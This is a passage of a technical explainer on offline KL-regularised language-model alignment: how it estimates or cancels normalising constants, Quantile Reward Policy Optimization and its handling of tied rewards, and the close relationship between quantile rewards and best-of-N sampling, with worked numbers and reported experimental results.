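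Sampling works when β is larger. At β = 1 the exact value is 0.5, and a hundred samples estimate it with a standard deviation of about 0.13. At β = 0.5 the exact value is 1, and a thousand samples give a standard deviation of about 0.12. The corresponding optimal policies are only 0.5 and 2 nats from the reference policy.

### Rewards that only record pass or fail

The Gaussian example is also a hard case because its highest rewards are so rare. If a response earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the reference policy passes with probability p, then

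Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

and estimating Z only requires counting passes. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exact value of β log Z is 0.770. Ten samples give these estimates:

| Passes out of ten | Probability | Estimate of β log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.770 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.839 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.880 or more |

Once the sample contains a pass, the estimate is good. When p exp(1/β) is large, β log Z is close to 1 + β log p. Overestimating p by a factor of two therefore shifts the target log-ratios by only 0.69 nats, however small β is, compared with an error of 37 nats in the Gaussian example.

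Samples with no passes are dangerous because they give an estimate of Z = 1. Failed responses then have a target log-ratio of zero, so training leaves their probabilities roughly unchanged, which does little harm. But if the dataset also has a correct answer from a stronger model, that answer's target log-ratio becomes 10. This is a 22,000-fold increase in probability, when the correct increase is tenfold. A developer could avoid this by dropping prompts that the reference policy never solved in the sample, but that would remove the hardest prompts.

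*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses this kind of estimate, averaging exp(R/β) over several reference responses to each prompt. It deals mainly with rewards for right and wrong answers, where the method works best. The method should work similarly well for a test suite's pass rate if the reference policy sometimes passes every test. For the continuous scores of a reward model, Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward so that its distribution, and hence Z, is known in advance.

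### Using the other responses to a prompt

A dataset with several responses per prompt allows an approach that takes less compute. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* computes R − β × log-ratio for each response and subtracts the group's average of this quantity, which takes the place of V(x). If the responses come from one sampler that covers everything the reference policy can write, the only policy with zero loss is π*. The expected loss for a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the loss with unlimited responses. Small groups therefore reduce the expected loss without changing which policy minimises it, except that a group of one makes the loss zero for every policy.

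*GVPO++* (2026) states the general condition that if the weights on the responses to a prompt sum to zero, β log Z(x) drops out of the weighted sum, because it is the same for every response. A pair with weights of +1 and −1 is the simplest case. These methods cancel the constant rather than estimate it, so they have the same weakness as pairs, which is that the loss doesn't change when every log-ratio in the group shifts by the same amount.

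Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, keep DRO's regression but replace the value network with a sum over the dataset's responses to the prompt:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(R(x,y_j)/β)

Reward Partitioning Optimization's formula for Z(x) is exact if the dataset contains every possible response once. With only a few sampled responses, it doesn't estimate Z(x), because each term includes the tiny probability of one response. An estimate that averaged exp(R/β) over reference samples would leave that probability out.

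With a single response, the sum has one term, so the reward cancels and the target log-ratio becomes −log π_ref(y|x). The loss is then zero only when the model gives that response probability one. With several responses, zero loss requires their probabilities to sum to one, which leaves zero probability for any response outside the dataset. If the reference policy gives a 200-token response an average probability of one half per token, the response starts with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁹. Its log-probability must rise by over a hundred nats to reach the target, while standardised rewards differ by only a few units. Unless the code normalises by length, the method should therefore behave much like imitation of the whole dataset.

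The results are consistent with this reading. Faye and colleagues trained Flan-T5 models on UltraFeedback with β = 1 and had two language models judge the answers. The table shows how often each judge preferred their method to the alternative.

| Model size | Over supervised baseline: Mistral / Llama judge (%) | Over KTO: Mistral / Llama judge (%) | Over DRO: Mistral / Llama judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
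| 77 million | 82.8 / 63.7 | 82.6 / 65.8 | 84.0 / 65.3 |
| 783 million | 84.2 / 73.0 | 86.5 / 72.3 | 84.9 / 74.8 |
| 2.85 billion | 83.0 / 68.4 | 93.6 / 61.2 | 83.2 / 67.2 |

The new method's win rates over DRO are almost the same as those over the supervised baseline, which suggests that DRO gained little in this replication. Richemond and colleagues, however, reported that DRO won about 80% of comparisons with its starting model. KTO also ran at β = 1, its worst setting in their search. The published sample answers from DRO and KTO are a sentence or two long, while the new method's are fuller, as would be expected from imitating UltraFeedback's responses.

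Removing Ẑ(x) and regressing on the raw reward made the model much worse, and the judges preferred the full method in over 90% of comparisons. Faye and colleagues conclude that normalisation is essential, but the same result would follow if the sum's main effect were to make the model imitate the training responses. They list the dependence on coverage among the method's limitations, and note that the estimate can't extrapolate beyond the responses in the data.

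### Normalising constants for partial responses

The exact solution also assigns a value to an unfinished response. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, add up π* over all the responses that start with the same prefix and obtain

π*(prefix|x) = π_ref(prefix|x) exp(V(x,prefix)) / Z(x)

Here exp(V) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's completions of that prefix. In the four-response example, suppose that C and D begin with the same word and A and B don't. The word has a reference probability of 0.3, and the average of exp(R) over its two continuations is 11.6. Its probability under π* is 0.3 × 11.6 / 4.70 = 0.74, which is the combined probability of C and D. So a single reward for a complete answer can indicate which early steps were promising.

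Choi and colleagues' method, GN-IVO, samples K responses to a prompt and cuts them all at the same randomly chosen point. It divides each prefix's probability ratio π/π_ref by the group's sum, which cancels Z(x). It then trains the resulting shares to match the complete responses' shares of exp(R/β). Without the cut, this is InfoNCA's loss. Choi and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the prefix values up to a constant, but their proof uses the raw weights exp(R/β). In the experiments, they divide these weights by the group's total for stability, which generally shifts the optimum for prefixes.

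GN-IVO generates new responses in every round and uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so it isn't an offline method. Its experiments are still useful here because they test DRO, also run online, on much newer models than T5. The other baselines include GRPO; RLOO, a similar method that compares each response with the average of the others; and OREO, which extends DRO by learning a value for every step. The table gives the percentage of AMC 2023 competition mathematics problems solved and a combined reward (the geometric mean) for three writing tasks.

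| Method | AMC, Llama 3.1 8B | AMC, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Writing, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Writing, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.5 | 52.5 | not reported | not reported |
| DRO | 22.5 | 55.0 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| OREO | 27.5 | 55.0 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| RLOO | 35.0 | 57.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| GRPO | 35.0 | 60.0 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| GN-IVO, complete responses only | not reported | not reported | 1.06 | 1.48 |
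| GN-IVO | 42.5 | 62.5 | 1.15 | 1.63 |

The mathematics results are fragile. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so GN-IVO's lead over GRPO is only three problems on Llama and one on Qwen. On OlympiadBench, a larger set, GRPO was ahead on Llama (18.8 to 17.3) and slightly behind on Qwen (39.2 to 39.8). The writing scores show a clearer advantage for GN-IVO, although they are the best of three training runs.

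DRO generated one response per prompt in each round, while GN-IVO, GRPO and RLOO generated K, so DRO's middling results don't isolate the effect of learning V. OREO's writing scores are more informative. It learns a value for every token and does worse than DRO, which learns one per prompt. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training an accurate value network at each step. GN-IVO improved as K grew, and its lead over GRPO was widest at K = 2. It reached higher rewards with β at 0.1 or 0.2 than at 0.5 or 1.

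Prefixes also matter to an offline method, Reward Alignment Optimization (RAO). Li, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, use a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response, then train the policy towards those targets. They rely on a principle that they call prefix consistency, which links the normalising constants of prompts that share a prefix. The exact solution implies one such link. If a prompt plus the first token of a response counts as a new prompt, then

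Z(x) = Σ_token π_ref(token|x) Z(x followed by token)

provided that the reward of the complete text stays the same. The constants for different prompts are therefore not independent unknowns, and information about one constrains the others.

Li and colleagues use the principle to separate differences in reward from the prompt's constant, so RAO can use reward information across prompts as well as within them. They report that RAO consistently outperformed existing direct alignment methods on several base models and that it prevents the probability of preferred responses from falling. Such a fall is a common symptom of likelihood displacement, but π* itself sometimes lowers a preferred response's probability, as it does for B in the pair A and B. If RAO always prevents the fall, its targets must sometimes differ from those of π*.

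## Replacing a reward by its rank: Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

The distribution of a real reward model's scores is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, so no formula for Z(x) is available. In Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues replace the score with the response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If ties are rare, these ranks have the same distribution for every prompt, so the normalising constant Z(x) depends only on β.

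### The quantile reward

Let F_x(r) be the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy for prompt x has a reward of r or less. The quantile reward of a response y is

R_q(x,y) = F_x(R(x,y)) = Pr[ R(x,y′) ≤ R(x,y) ], with y′ sampled from π_ref

A response with R_q = 0.8 scores at least as high as 80% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The comparison responses y′ must come from the reference policy, but the response being scored, y, need not.

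Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves R_q unchanged. R_q is therefore unaffected by the arbitrary offset of a Bradley–Terry reward model and by differences in reward spread between prompts, to which REBEL is sensitive. This also makes the scale of β comparable across tasks. But R_q doesn't preserve the distance between two rewards, only the share of reference responses whose rewards lie between them.

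To see why R_q is uniform, suppose that F_x is continuous and strictly increasing. For a response sampled from the reference policy and any α between 0 and 1,

Pr[R_q ≤ α] = Pr[F_x(R) ≤ α] = Pr[R ≤ F_x⁻¹(α)] = F_x(F_x⁻¹(α)) = α

The second step applies the inverse function to both sides of the inequality, and the third uses the definition of F_x. A quantity that is at most α with probability α, for every α in [0,1], is uniform on [0,1]. For example, 30% of the reference policy's responses rank in its bottom 30%, however skewed the rewards are.

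The four-response example breaks the assumption. A, B, C and D have quantile rewards of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.65 under the reference policy, whereas a uniform variable on [0, 1] averages 0.5. Strictly speaking, every language model breaks the assumption, because the possible responses form a countable set and their rewards cannot fill a continuous range. The assumption is a good approximation when no single reward value has much probability.

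### The constant and the loss

Z is the average of exp(R_q/β) over the reference policy's responses. Since R_q is uniform, this average is a simple integral:

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^{1/β} − 1)

The prompt no longer appears in it. Substituting R_q and Z_q into the log-ratio equation, and penalising the squared error, gives the QRPO loss:

L_QRPO = E[ ( R_q(x,y) − β log Z_q − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

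One response per prompt is enough. The regression is the same as DRO's, but with a known constant in place of the learned V(x), so there is no second network to train that could memorise the rewards.

When β is small, e^{1/β} can be too large to compute directly. At β = 0.01 it is e¹⁰⁰, which overflows single-precision arithmetic. Matrenok and colleagues therefore drop the −1 and use log Z_q ≈ log β + 1/β, so the constant in the loss becomes 1 + β log β. This changes the constant by only about five millionths at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it gives 1 instead of 0.541. Because no quantile reward exceeds 1, no response could then have a positive target. The exact formula is therefore the better choice when β is large.

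### The algorithm

QRPO does all its sampling and scoring before training starts:

1. For each response in the dataset, calculate its reward and its log-probability under the reference policy.
2. For each prompt, sample n responses from the reference policy and score them with the same reward function.
3. Estimate each training response's R_q as the fraction of the prompt's n reference rewards that are no higher than its own.
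4. Starting from the reference policy, minimise the loss by gradient descent on the dataset.

If a training response scores 0.17 and eight of ten reference responses score 0.17 or less, its estimated R_q is 0.8. Training requires only the scores of the reference responses, but the responses themselves can also be used as off-policy training data.

The reference samples have to follow the reference policy's own distribution, so Matrenok and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens. In early trials, more conservative sampling made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse. The sampling is easy to run in parallel, and those trials used up to 200 responses per prompt. The main experiments used 1 per prompt for the chat dataset Magpie-Air, 3 for UltraFeedback and 20 for a set of LeetCode programming problems.

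### Targets at β = 0.1

At β = 0.1, Z_q is about 2,203 and β log Z_q is 0.770. The table shows the loss's targets at several quantiles. The last column is π*/π_ref, the factor by which the response's probability should change.

| Quantile reward | Calibrated target | Target log-ratio | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.570 | −5.70 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | −0.370 | −3.70 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.170 | −1.70 | 0.18 |
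| 0.8 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 1.30 | 3.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.230 | 2.30 | 10.0 |

A response's probability should rise only if it beats 77% of the reference policy's responses. The largest possible increase is a factor of about 1/β. A stronger model's response that beats everything the reference policy writes therefore has a target of about ten times its reference probability, regardless of the margin.

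### The gradient and the effect of β

Gradient descent moves the parameters along

2β [ R_q − β log Z_q − β × log-ratio ] ∇log π(y|x)

As in any squared regression on the log-ratio, the push weakens as the log-ratio approaches its target and reverses once the log-ratio passes it. For a response at quantile 0.9 with β = 0.1, the bracket is 0.130 at the start, 0.030 when the log-ratio is 1, and −0.070 when it is 2.

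When the responses come from the current policy, the same expression can be read as an online policy-gradient update, with β log Z_q as the baseline for the KL-penalized reward. Methods such as GRPO calculate a separate baseline for each prompt, but QRPO can use one constant because the rank already accounts for how well the reference policy does on the prompt.

Lowering β raises the threshold towards 1:

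| β | Threshold β log Z_q | Share of reference responses above it | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.541 | 46% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 times |

With a small β, the optimal policy concentrates on the reference policy's rare best responses, and all the others lose probability. Integrating π* above the threshold shows that the best responses receive a total probability of about 1 − β. At β = 0.01, the top 4.6% of reference responses receive 99% of the probability. A response sampled from the reference policy is therefore very likely to be one that training should make less probable.

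Matrenok and colleagues saw this in training. When they trained on responses from the reference policy, the average probability of those responses fell at every β tested between 0.0001 and 0.1. They also trained on a preference dataset in which the average R_q was about 0.91 for preferred responses and about 0.45 for rejected ones. At β = 0.1, the threshold lies between these averages, and the preferred responses became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely. With β between 0.0001 and 0.01, both became less likely. At β = 0.01 this is expected, since both averages are below the threshold of 0.954.

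Even at β = 0.1, the preferred responses became less likely at first. Their initial calibrated target averaged about 0.14, compared with −0.32 for the rejected responses, so training pushed the rejected responses down more than twice as strongly as it pushed the preferred ones up. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the downward push also lowered the probability of the preferred responses until the model learned to distinguish the two.

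A small β partly brings back likelihood displacement. QRPO sets a separate target for each training response, but if nearly all the targets are negative, probability has to move to responses outside the dataset, which the loss does not directly control. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003 and explain them by generalisation. If the model lowers the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones, it may raise the probability of even better responses it never saw in training. They also report that runs with a small β improved quickly and then degraded sharply. For models that must handle many tasks, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of training with newly sampled responses.

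When β is this small, the exact targets can hardly matter. At β = 0.0003, a median response has a target log-ratio of about −1,660 nats. No sensible training run would get close to that, and a model that reached it would probably be useless. The loss then mainly determines which responses training pushes down and how hard, and the learning rate and stopping time determine how far the model moves.

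### Noise in the estimated ranks

With n reference responses, each comparison is a coin flip that the training response wins (or ties) with probability q, its true quantile. The estimated quantile is the average of n such flips, so it is correct on average and has a standard error of

√( q(1−q) / n )

| Reference responses | Standard error at q = 0.5 | at q = 0.8 | at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
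| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

These errors are bounded and average to zero. Because the loss is squared, the best fit to a noisy target is its mean, which is therefore correct. When β is small, the errors in sampled estimates of β log Z for a reward model's raw scores are neither bounded nor zero on average.

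However, the errors average out only across prompts, which requires the model to generalise from one prompt to another. All the training responses to one prompt are ranked against the same reference scores, so an unusually good set of reference responses lowers all their ranks.

Small errors in rank can also become large errors in probability, because the target log-ratio is the calibrated target divided by β. With 20 reference responses and q = 0.8, the standard error of 0.09 in the rank becomes 0.9 nats in the log-ratio at β = 0.1 and 9 nats at β = 0.01.

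The estimate can also be too coarse. With n reference responses, its highest value below 1 is (n−1)/n. A response that loses even one comparison therefore falls below the threshold unless n is at least 5 at β = 0.1, 22 at β = 0.01, or 145 at β = 0.001. With fewer reference responses, training raises the probability of only those responses that score at least as high as every reference response.

How much this matters depends on the source of the training responses. A response from a stronger model usually lies near the top of the reference distribution, where the standard error is small and a few comparisons are enough to estimate its rank. According to Matrenok and colleagues, one to three reference responses are enough for a high-quality offline dataset, while data from the reference policy benefit from more.

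### Training with one reference response

With a single reference response (n = 1), a training response gets a quantile reward of 1 if it scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it doesn't. At β = 0.1, these rewards give calibrated targets of 0.230 and −0.770. A response at the true median should have a target of −0.270, but it gets one of the other two values with equal probability.

The method can still learn from such crude labels because a response's chance of winning equals its true quantile. On the preference dataset described above, a preferred response would win about 91% of the time and a rejected one about 45%. A network that sees tens of thousands of prompts can learn what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, just as it can learn from noisy human comparisons.

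The label also resembles a preference, since it records only whether one response beats another. Unlike DPO, QRPO never trains on the reference response in this comparison. It uses the result to set an absolute target for the training response, so it can raise the probabilities of both responses in a preference pair, or lower both.

A small β makes the push much stronger for losses than for wins. At β = 0.0003, the value used for the best Magpie-Air models, the initial calibrated target is about 0.0024 for a win and −0.9976 for a loss, so the push on losing responses is about 410 times stronger. With these settings, QRPO in effect trains the model away from any response whose reward is lower than that of one sample from the reference policy.

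### Reshaping the quantile

A uniform reward isn't the only one with a known constant. For any function f on [0,1], the reward f(R_q) has the normalising constant

Z_f = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

f should be increasing, so that better responses get higher rewards, and the integral must be finite, which is guaranteed if f has an upper bound. If the integral has no formula, a developer can calculate it numerically once for each β, because it is the same for every prompt. The last column of this table, which follows from the formulas, gives the quantile at which a response's probability stays the same when β = 0.1.

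| f(t) | Z_f | Break-even quantile at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| t | β(e^{1/β} − 1) | 0.770 |
| log t | β/(β + 1) | 0.787 |
| √t | 2β[β + (1 − β)e^{1/β}] | 0.686 |
| Inverse normal CDF | exp(1/(2β²)) | 0.9999997 |

The formula for log t follows because exp((log t)/β) is t^{1/β}, whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/(1/β + 1). This transformation is closely related to best-of-N sampling. Matrenok and colleagues report that the transformation did slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary experiments.

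The inverse normal CDF turns uniform ranks back into a bell curve, with the same mean and spread for every prompt. The inverse CDF of any other distribution would give the rewards that distribution's shape. But the same β can then have a very different effect. For the bell curve at β = 0.1, the break-even point is five standard deviations above the mean, which only about one reference response in 3.5 million exceeds. Setting β to about 0.68 would bring the break-even point back to the 77th percentile.

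For functions that are bounded above and have a positive slope at t = 1, Matrenok and colleagues recommend scaling β by that slope, because a small β makes the top ranks dominate the integral. The slope of √t at t = 1 is one half, so √t needs about half the β that the plain quantile does.

Even with an exact constant, targets can be unusable when n is small. An estimated quantile of 0 makes log t minus infinity, and the inverse normal CDF is infinite at both 0 and 1. At n = 1, every response would have an infinite target under the inverse normal CDF, so a developer would need to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1. When f is curved, noise in the ranks is also no longer guaranteed to average out, because the average of f over noisy ranks generally differs from f of the true rank.

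### When many responses tie

The assumption that quantile rewards are uniformly distributed fails most clearly with a pass/fail reward. Suppose the reference policy passes 20% of the time and β = 0.1. A passing response has R_q = 1. A failing response scores at least as high as every other failure, so it has R_q = 0.8. The continuous formula gives a threshold of 0.770, so the loss trains the policy to make failures 1.35 times as likely and passes 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. The probabilities would then sum to 3.08 instead of 1.

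For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula. If the i-th reward value has probability p_i under the reference policy and quantile c_i, then

Z = Σ_i p_i exp(c_i/β)

In the pass/fail example this is 0.8e⁸ + 0.2e¹⁰, or about 6,790, and the threshold is 0.882. A failing response is now below the threshold, and its probability should fall to 0.44 times its reference value. A passing response should become 3.24 times as likely, which gives a pass rate of 65%. The formula requires an estimate of each p_i for every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues intend it for fewer than about ten reward values, and they do not establish how noisy the resulting targets are.

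Comparing the two formulas gives a general bound on the error caused by ties. For each reward value, the continuous formula integrates exp(t/β) from c_i − p_i to c_i, while the discrete one uses the largest value in that range, exp(c_i/β), throughout. The continuous threshold is therefore never too high, and is too low by at most the largest p_i. If no reward value has more than 1% of the probability, the threshold is off by at most 0.01, which changes the log-ratio by at most 0.1 nats at β = 0.1.

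When β is small, ties at the top score matter most. If a share p of reference responses has the top score, their probability can't rise by more than a factor of 1/p, but the continuous formula gives a factor of 1/β. That is impossible when p is greater than β, so the assumption becomes harder to satisfy as β falls.

Even with the correct constant, the quantile reward treats hard and easy pass/fail prompts very differently, because the gap between the rewards for a pass and a failure is 1 − (1 − p) = p, where p is the pass rate. The table shows the consequences at β = 0.1.

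| Reference pass rate | R_q of a failure | Change in a failure's probability, continuous formula | Change, discrete formula | Optimal pass rate, discrete formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | × 9.05 | × 1.00 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.95 | × 6.07 | × 0.97 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 0.80 | × 1.35 | × 0.44 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.50 | × 0.07 | × 0.01 | 99.3% |

The continuous formula raises the probability of failure on any prompt with a pass rate below 23%. The discrete formula corrects this, but it hardly changes the policy on prompts that the reference policy rarely solves. With the raw 0/1 reward and the same β, the optimal policy would pass more than 99% of the time on all four prompts. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), which studies online training with verifiable rewards, shows how the normalising constant for any two reward values relates to the prompt's pass rate, so in that setting Z(x) carries information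 about difficulty. The continuous version of QRPO uses one constant for all prompts, so that information can come only from the rank.

The gap is small on hard prompts because ties count as wins. If ties counted as losses, a failure would score 0 and a pass 1 − p, so the gap would be widest on the hardest prompts. Half credit for ties would make the gap one half at every pass rate. A failure would then score at most 0.5, which is below the continuous threshold at every β, but a pass would score 1 − p/2, which falls below 0.770 once the pass rate exceeds 46%. The continuous formula would therefore lower the probability of correct answers to easy prompts, so changing how ties are counted doesn't remove the need for a constant that fits the actual distribution.

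### Ties in the published method

Matrenok and colleagues use "less than or equal to" in the definition of R_q, the algorithm and the printed code for the loss, so ties count as full wins in all three. The printed code also uses only the constant for continuous rewards. They limit their main claims to rewards that can be treated as continuous and leave binary rewards to future work.

In the worst case, every reference response fails. A new failure then ties with all of them and gets an estimated R_q of 1, the same as a correct answer from a stronger model, so neither the continuous nor the discrete formula distinguishes the two. At β = 0.1, the target under the continuous formula is to make both ten times as likely. The discrete formula estimates the probability of failure as 1, so its threshold is exactly 1 and it leaves both unchanged. Having no passing reference response is not rare on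 hard prompts. If the reference policy passes 5% of the time, 20 samples contain no pass 36% of the time.

Chat reward models give scores with many decimal places, so different responses should rarely tie. Ties are a bigger concern in the LeetCode experiment, where the reward is the fraction of tests passed, with at least 20 tests per problem and usually about 100. Matrenok and colleagues chose this reward over a single pass/fail result partly because the theory assumes continuity, and partly because some tests check edge cases that the problem leaves unspecified, so one such test could make a nearly perfect program count as a failure. Programs can still tie under the fractional reward, since all those that crash on every test score 0 and all fully correct ones score 1, and both outcomes are probably common.

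For each problem, the same 20 programs served as both training responses and reference responses, so each program was also compared with itself. The selected QRPO model used β = 0.01, for which the threshold is 0.954. If 12 of the 20 programs fail every test, each of those 12 has an estimated R_q of 0.6, and the loss correctly lowers its probability. If all 20 fail every test, each has an estimated R_q of 1, and the loss wrongly raises its probability, with a target of 100 times the original. If six of the 20 pass every test, the loss correctly raises the probability of those six, but the target is again 100 times the original, which is too large because programs that together have 30% of the probability can gain at most a factor of 3.3.

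Matrenok and colleagues describe filters for this dataset that remove overlong examples and problems with fewer than 20 tests, but not problems on which all the programs tie. They don't report how often such ties occurred, so the effect on their results is unknown. Dropping these problems would be an easy fix and would lose little, because identical scores give no reason to prefer one program to another.

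## What a quantile reward makes the model aim for

The average of R_q over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, where the response with the higher reward wins and a tie counts as a win for the policy. Training on R_q aims to maximize this win rate minus the KL penalty, while training on the raw reward aims to maximize the average reward minus the same penalty. The two optimal policies generally differ, because a response can win nearly every comparison with only a slightly higher reward.

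The optimal policy for R_q is very close to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### The best-of-N distribution

If ties are negligible, best-of-N returns a particular response y when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be y, each with probability π_ref(y|x), and the others all lose with probability R_q^(N−1). So

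π_BoN(y|x) = N π_ref(y|x) R_q(x,y)^(N−1)

The factor R_q^(N − 1) equals exp((N − 1) log R_q), so best-of-N is the exact optimal policy for the reward log R_q with β = 1/(N − 1) and Z = 1/N. For a given β, N is 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 gives best-of-11.

The win rate and KL divergence follow from the same formula. Under best-of-N, the quantile u of the chosen response has density N u^(N−1), so its mean is N/(N + 1) and the mean of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence is the average of log(N u^(N−1)):

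KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-11 therefore has a win rate of 91.7% and a KL divergence of 1.49 nats.

If some responses are individually likely, the same one can appear more than once among the N draws. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for this case, which replaces the leading N with a factor between 1 and N. In the four-response example, best-of-11 raises D's probability from 0.10 to 0.69, a 6.9-fold increase rather than an 11-fold one.

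### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off

With continuous rewards, the plain quantile reward gives the highest win rate possible at any given KL divergence, because its objective is the win rate minus a multiple of that divergence. Best-of-N optimises log R_q instead, but it loses very little by doing so:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
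|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 11 | 1.49 | 91.67% | 91.70% |
| 101 | 3.63 | 99.02% | 99.02% |

The plain quantile reward also has an exact link to best-of-N. Suppose a sampler draws N from a Poisson distribution with mean 1/β, redrawing if N is zero, and returns the best of N reference responses. Before any redraw, the probability that no sampled response ranks above u is exp(−(1 − u)/β). Differentiating this gives a density proportional to exp(u/β), which is QRPO's optimal policy. Matrenok and colleagues describe that policy as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, best-of-9 is a closer match than the best-of-11 that this formula gives. Best-of-9 has the same 90% win rate as the optimal policy, and its KL divergence is 1.31 nats, compared with 1.30 for the optimal policy. The difference between the two choices of N becomes negligible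 as β gets smaller.

The optimal policy for the raw reward is less similar. The next table compares the three policies at a KL divergence of 1.49 nats, assuming the reference policy's rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

| Reward in the objective | β | Gain in average reward | Win rate | Largest increase in a response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.58σ | 1.73σ | 88.9% | no limit |
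| R_q | 0.083 | 1.60σ | 91.7% | 12 times |
| log R_q (best-of-11) | 0.1 | 1.59σ | 91.7% | 11 times |

For example, a response four standard deviations above the mean becomes about 220 times as likely under the optimum for the raw reward, but only about 12 times as likely under the optimum for R_q.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) places best-of-N in the same class as the policies that training methods produce, and treats it as the optimal policy to imitate. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 result that best-of-N achieves an optimal balance between win rate and KL divergence. With continuous rewards, best-of-N is very nearly optimal, but the exact optimum comes from the plain quantile reward.

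Other results connect best-of-N to the raw reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N becomes equivalent to the raw reward's optimal policy for long responses if N grows exponentially with length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N, under strong assumptions, by the raw reward's optimal policy with β proportional to the spread of the prompt's rewards. Under this approximation, using the same N for every prompt means a weaker KL penalty on prompts whose rewards vary little.

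A high win rate according to a reward model doesn't guarantee better responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses best-of-N when the reward model that picks the winner is imperfect. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of true reward. The bound involves a trade-off, because allowing larger increases over the reference probabilities gives access to good responses that the reference policy rarely produces but also magnifies the reward model's error.

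### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling costs N generations for every answer. Several methods train a model to produce similar answers with one generation. BOND does this by minimising a weighted sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and best-of-N:

L_BOND = (1 − w) KL(π_BoN‖π) + w KL(π‖π_BoN)

Minimizing KL(π_BoN‖π) amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N responses, a form of filtering. The gradient of KL(π‖π_BoN) is an online policy gradient for the reward log R_q with a KL penalty weighted by 1/(N − 1), so BOND has to generate responses during training.

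Sessa and colleagues tested the weights on news summarisation with a T5 model and N = 8, using 16 reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles. Equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the quantiles about as much as the policy gradient alone. Fine-tuning only on best-of-N responses did worse. This is some evidence against relying only on filtering, although the experiment covers one task and a small model.

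A practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses from an anchor, a model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the policy's. For each prompt, it generates one response from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A response of median quality loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, which is exactly its log-quantile.

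On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Google DeepMind also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. These results show that a crude rank estimate can work at scale when training is online, but not whether it also works with fixed data.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only KL(π‖π_BoN). Their method, vBoN, does so by using PPO to maximise an objective with the lower bound

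(N − 1) E_π[log F(x,y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

where F is the probability that a reference response scores strictly lower than y. Apart from the treatment of ties, dividing this by N − 1 gives the usual objective for log R_q. The method estimates F before training, so a larger N adds no sampling cost.

Amini and colleagues first tested steering GPT-2 towards positive film reviews. They identified the trained models that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Of these, 50% came from vBoN, 42% from DPO and 4% from PPO with the raw reward. When they used average reward instead of win rate, vBoN's share was still 50%, but DPO's fell to 10% and PPO's rose to 33%. As the theory predicts, the raw reward did relatively better on average reward.

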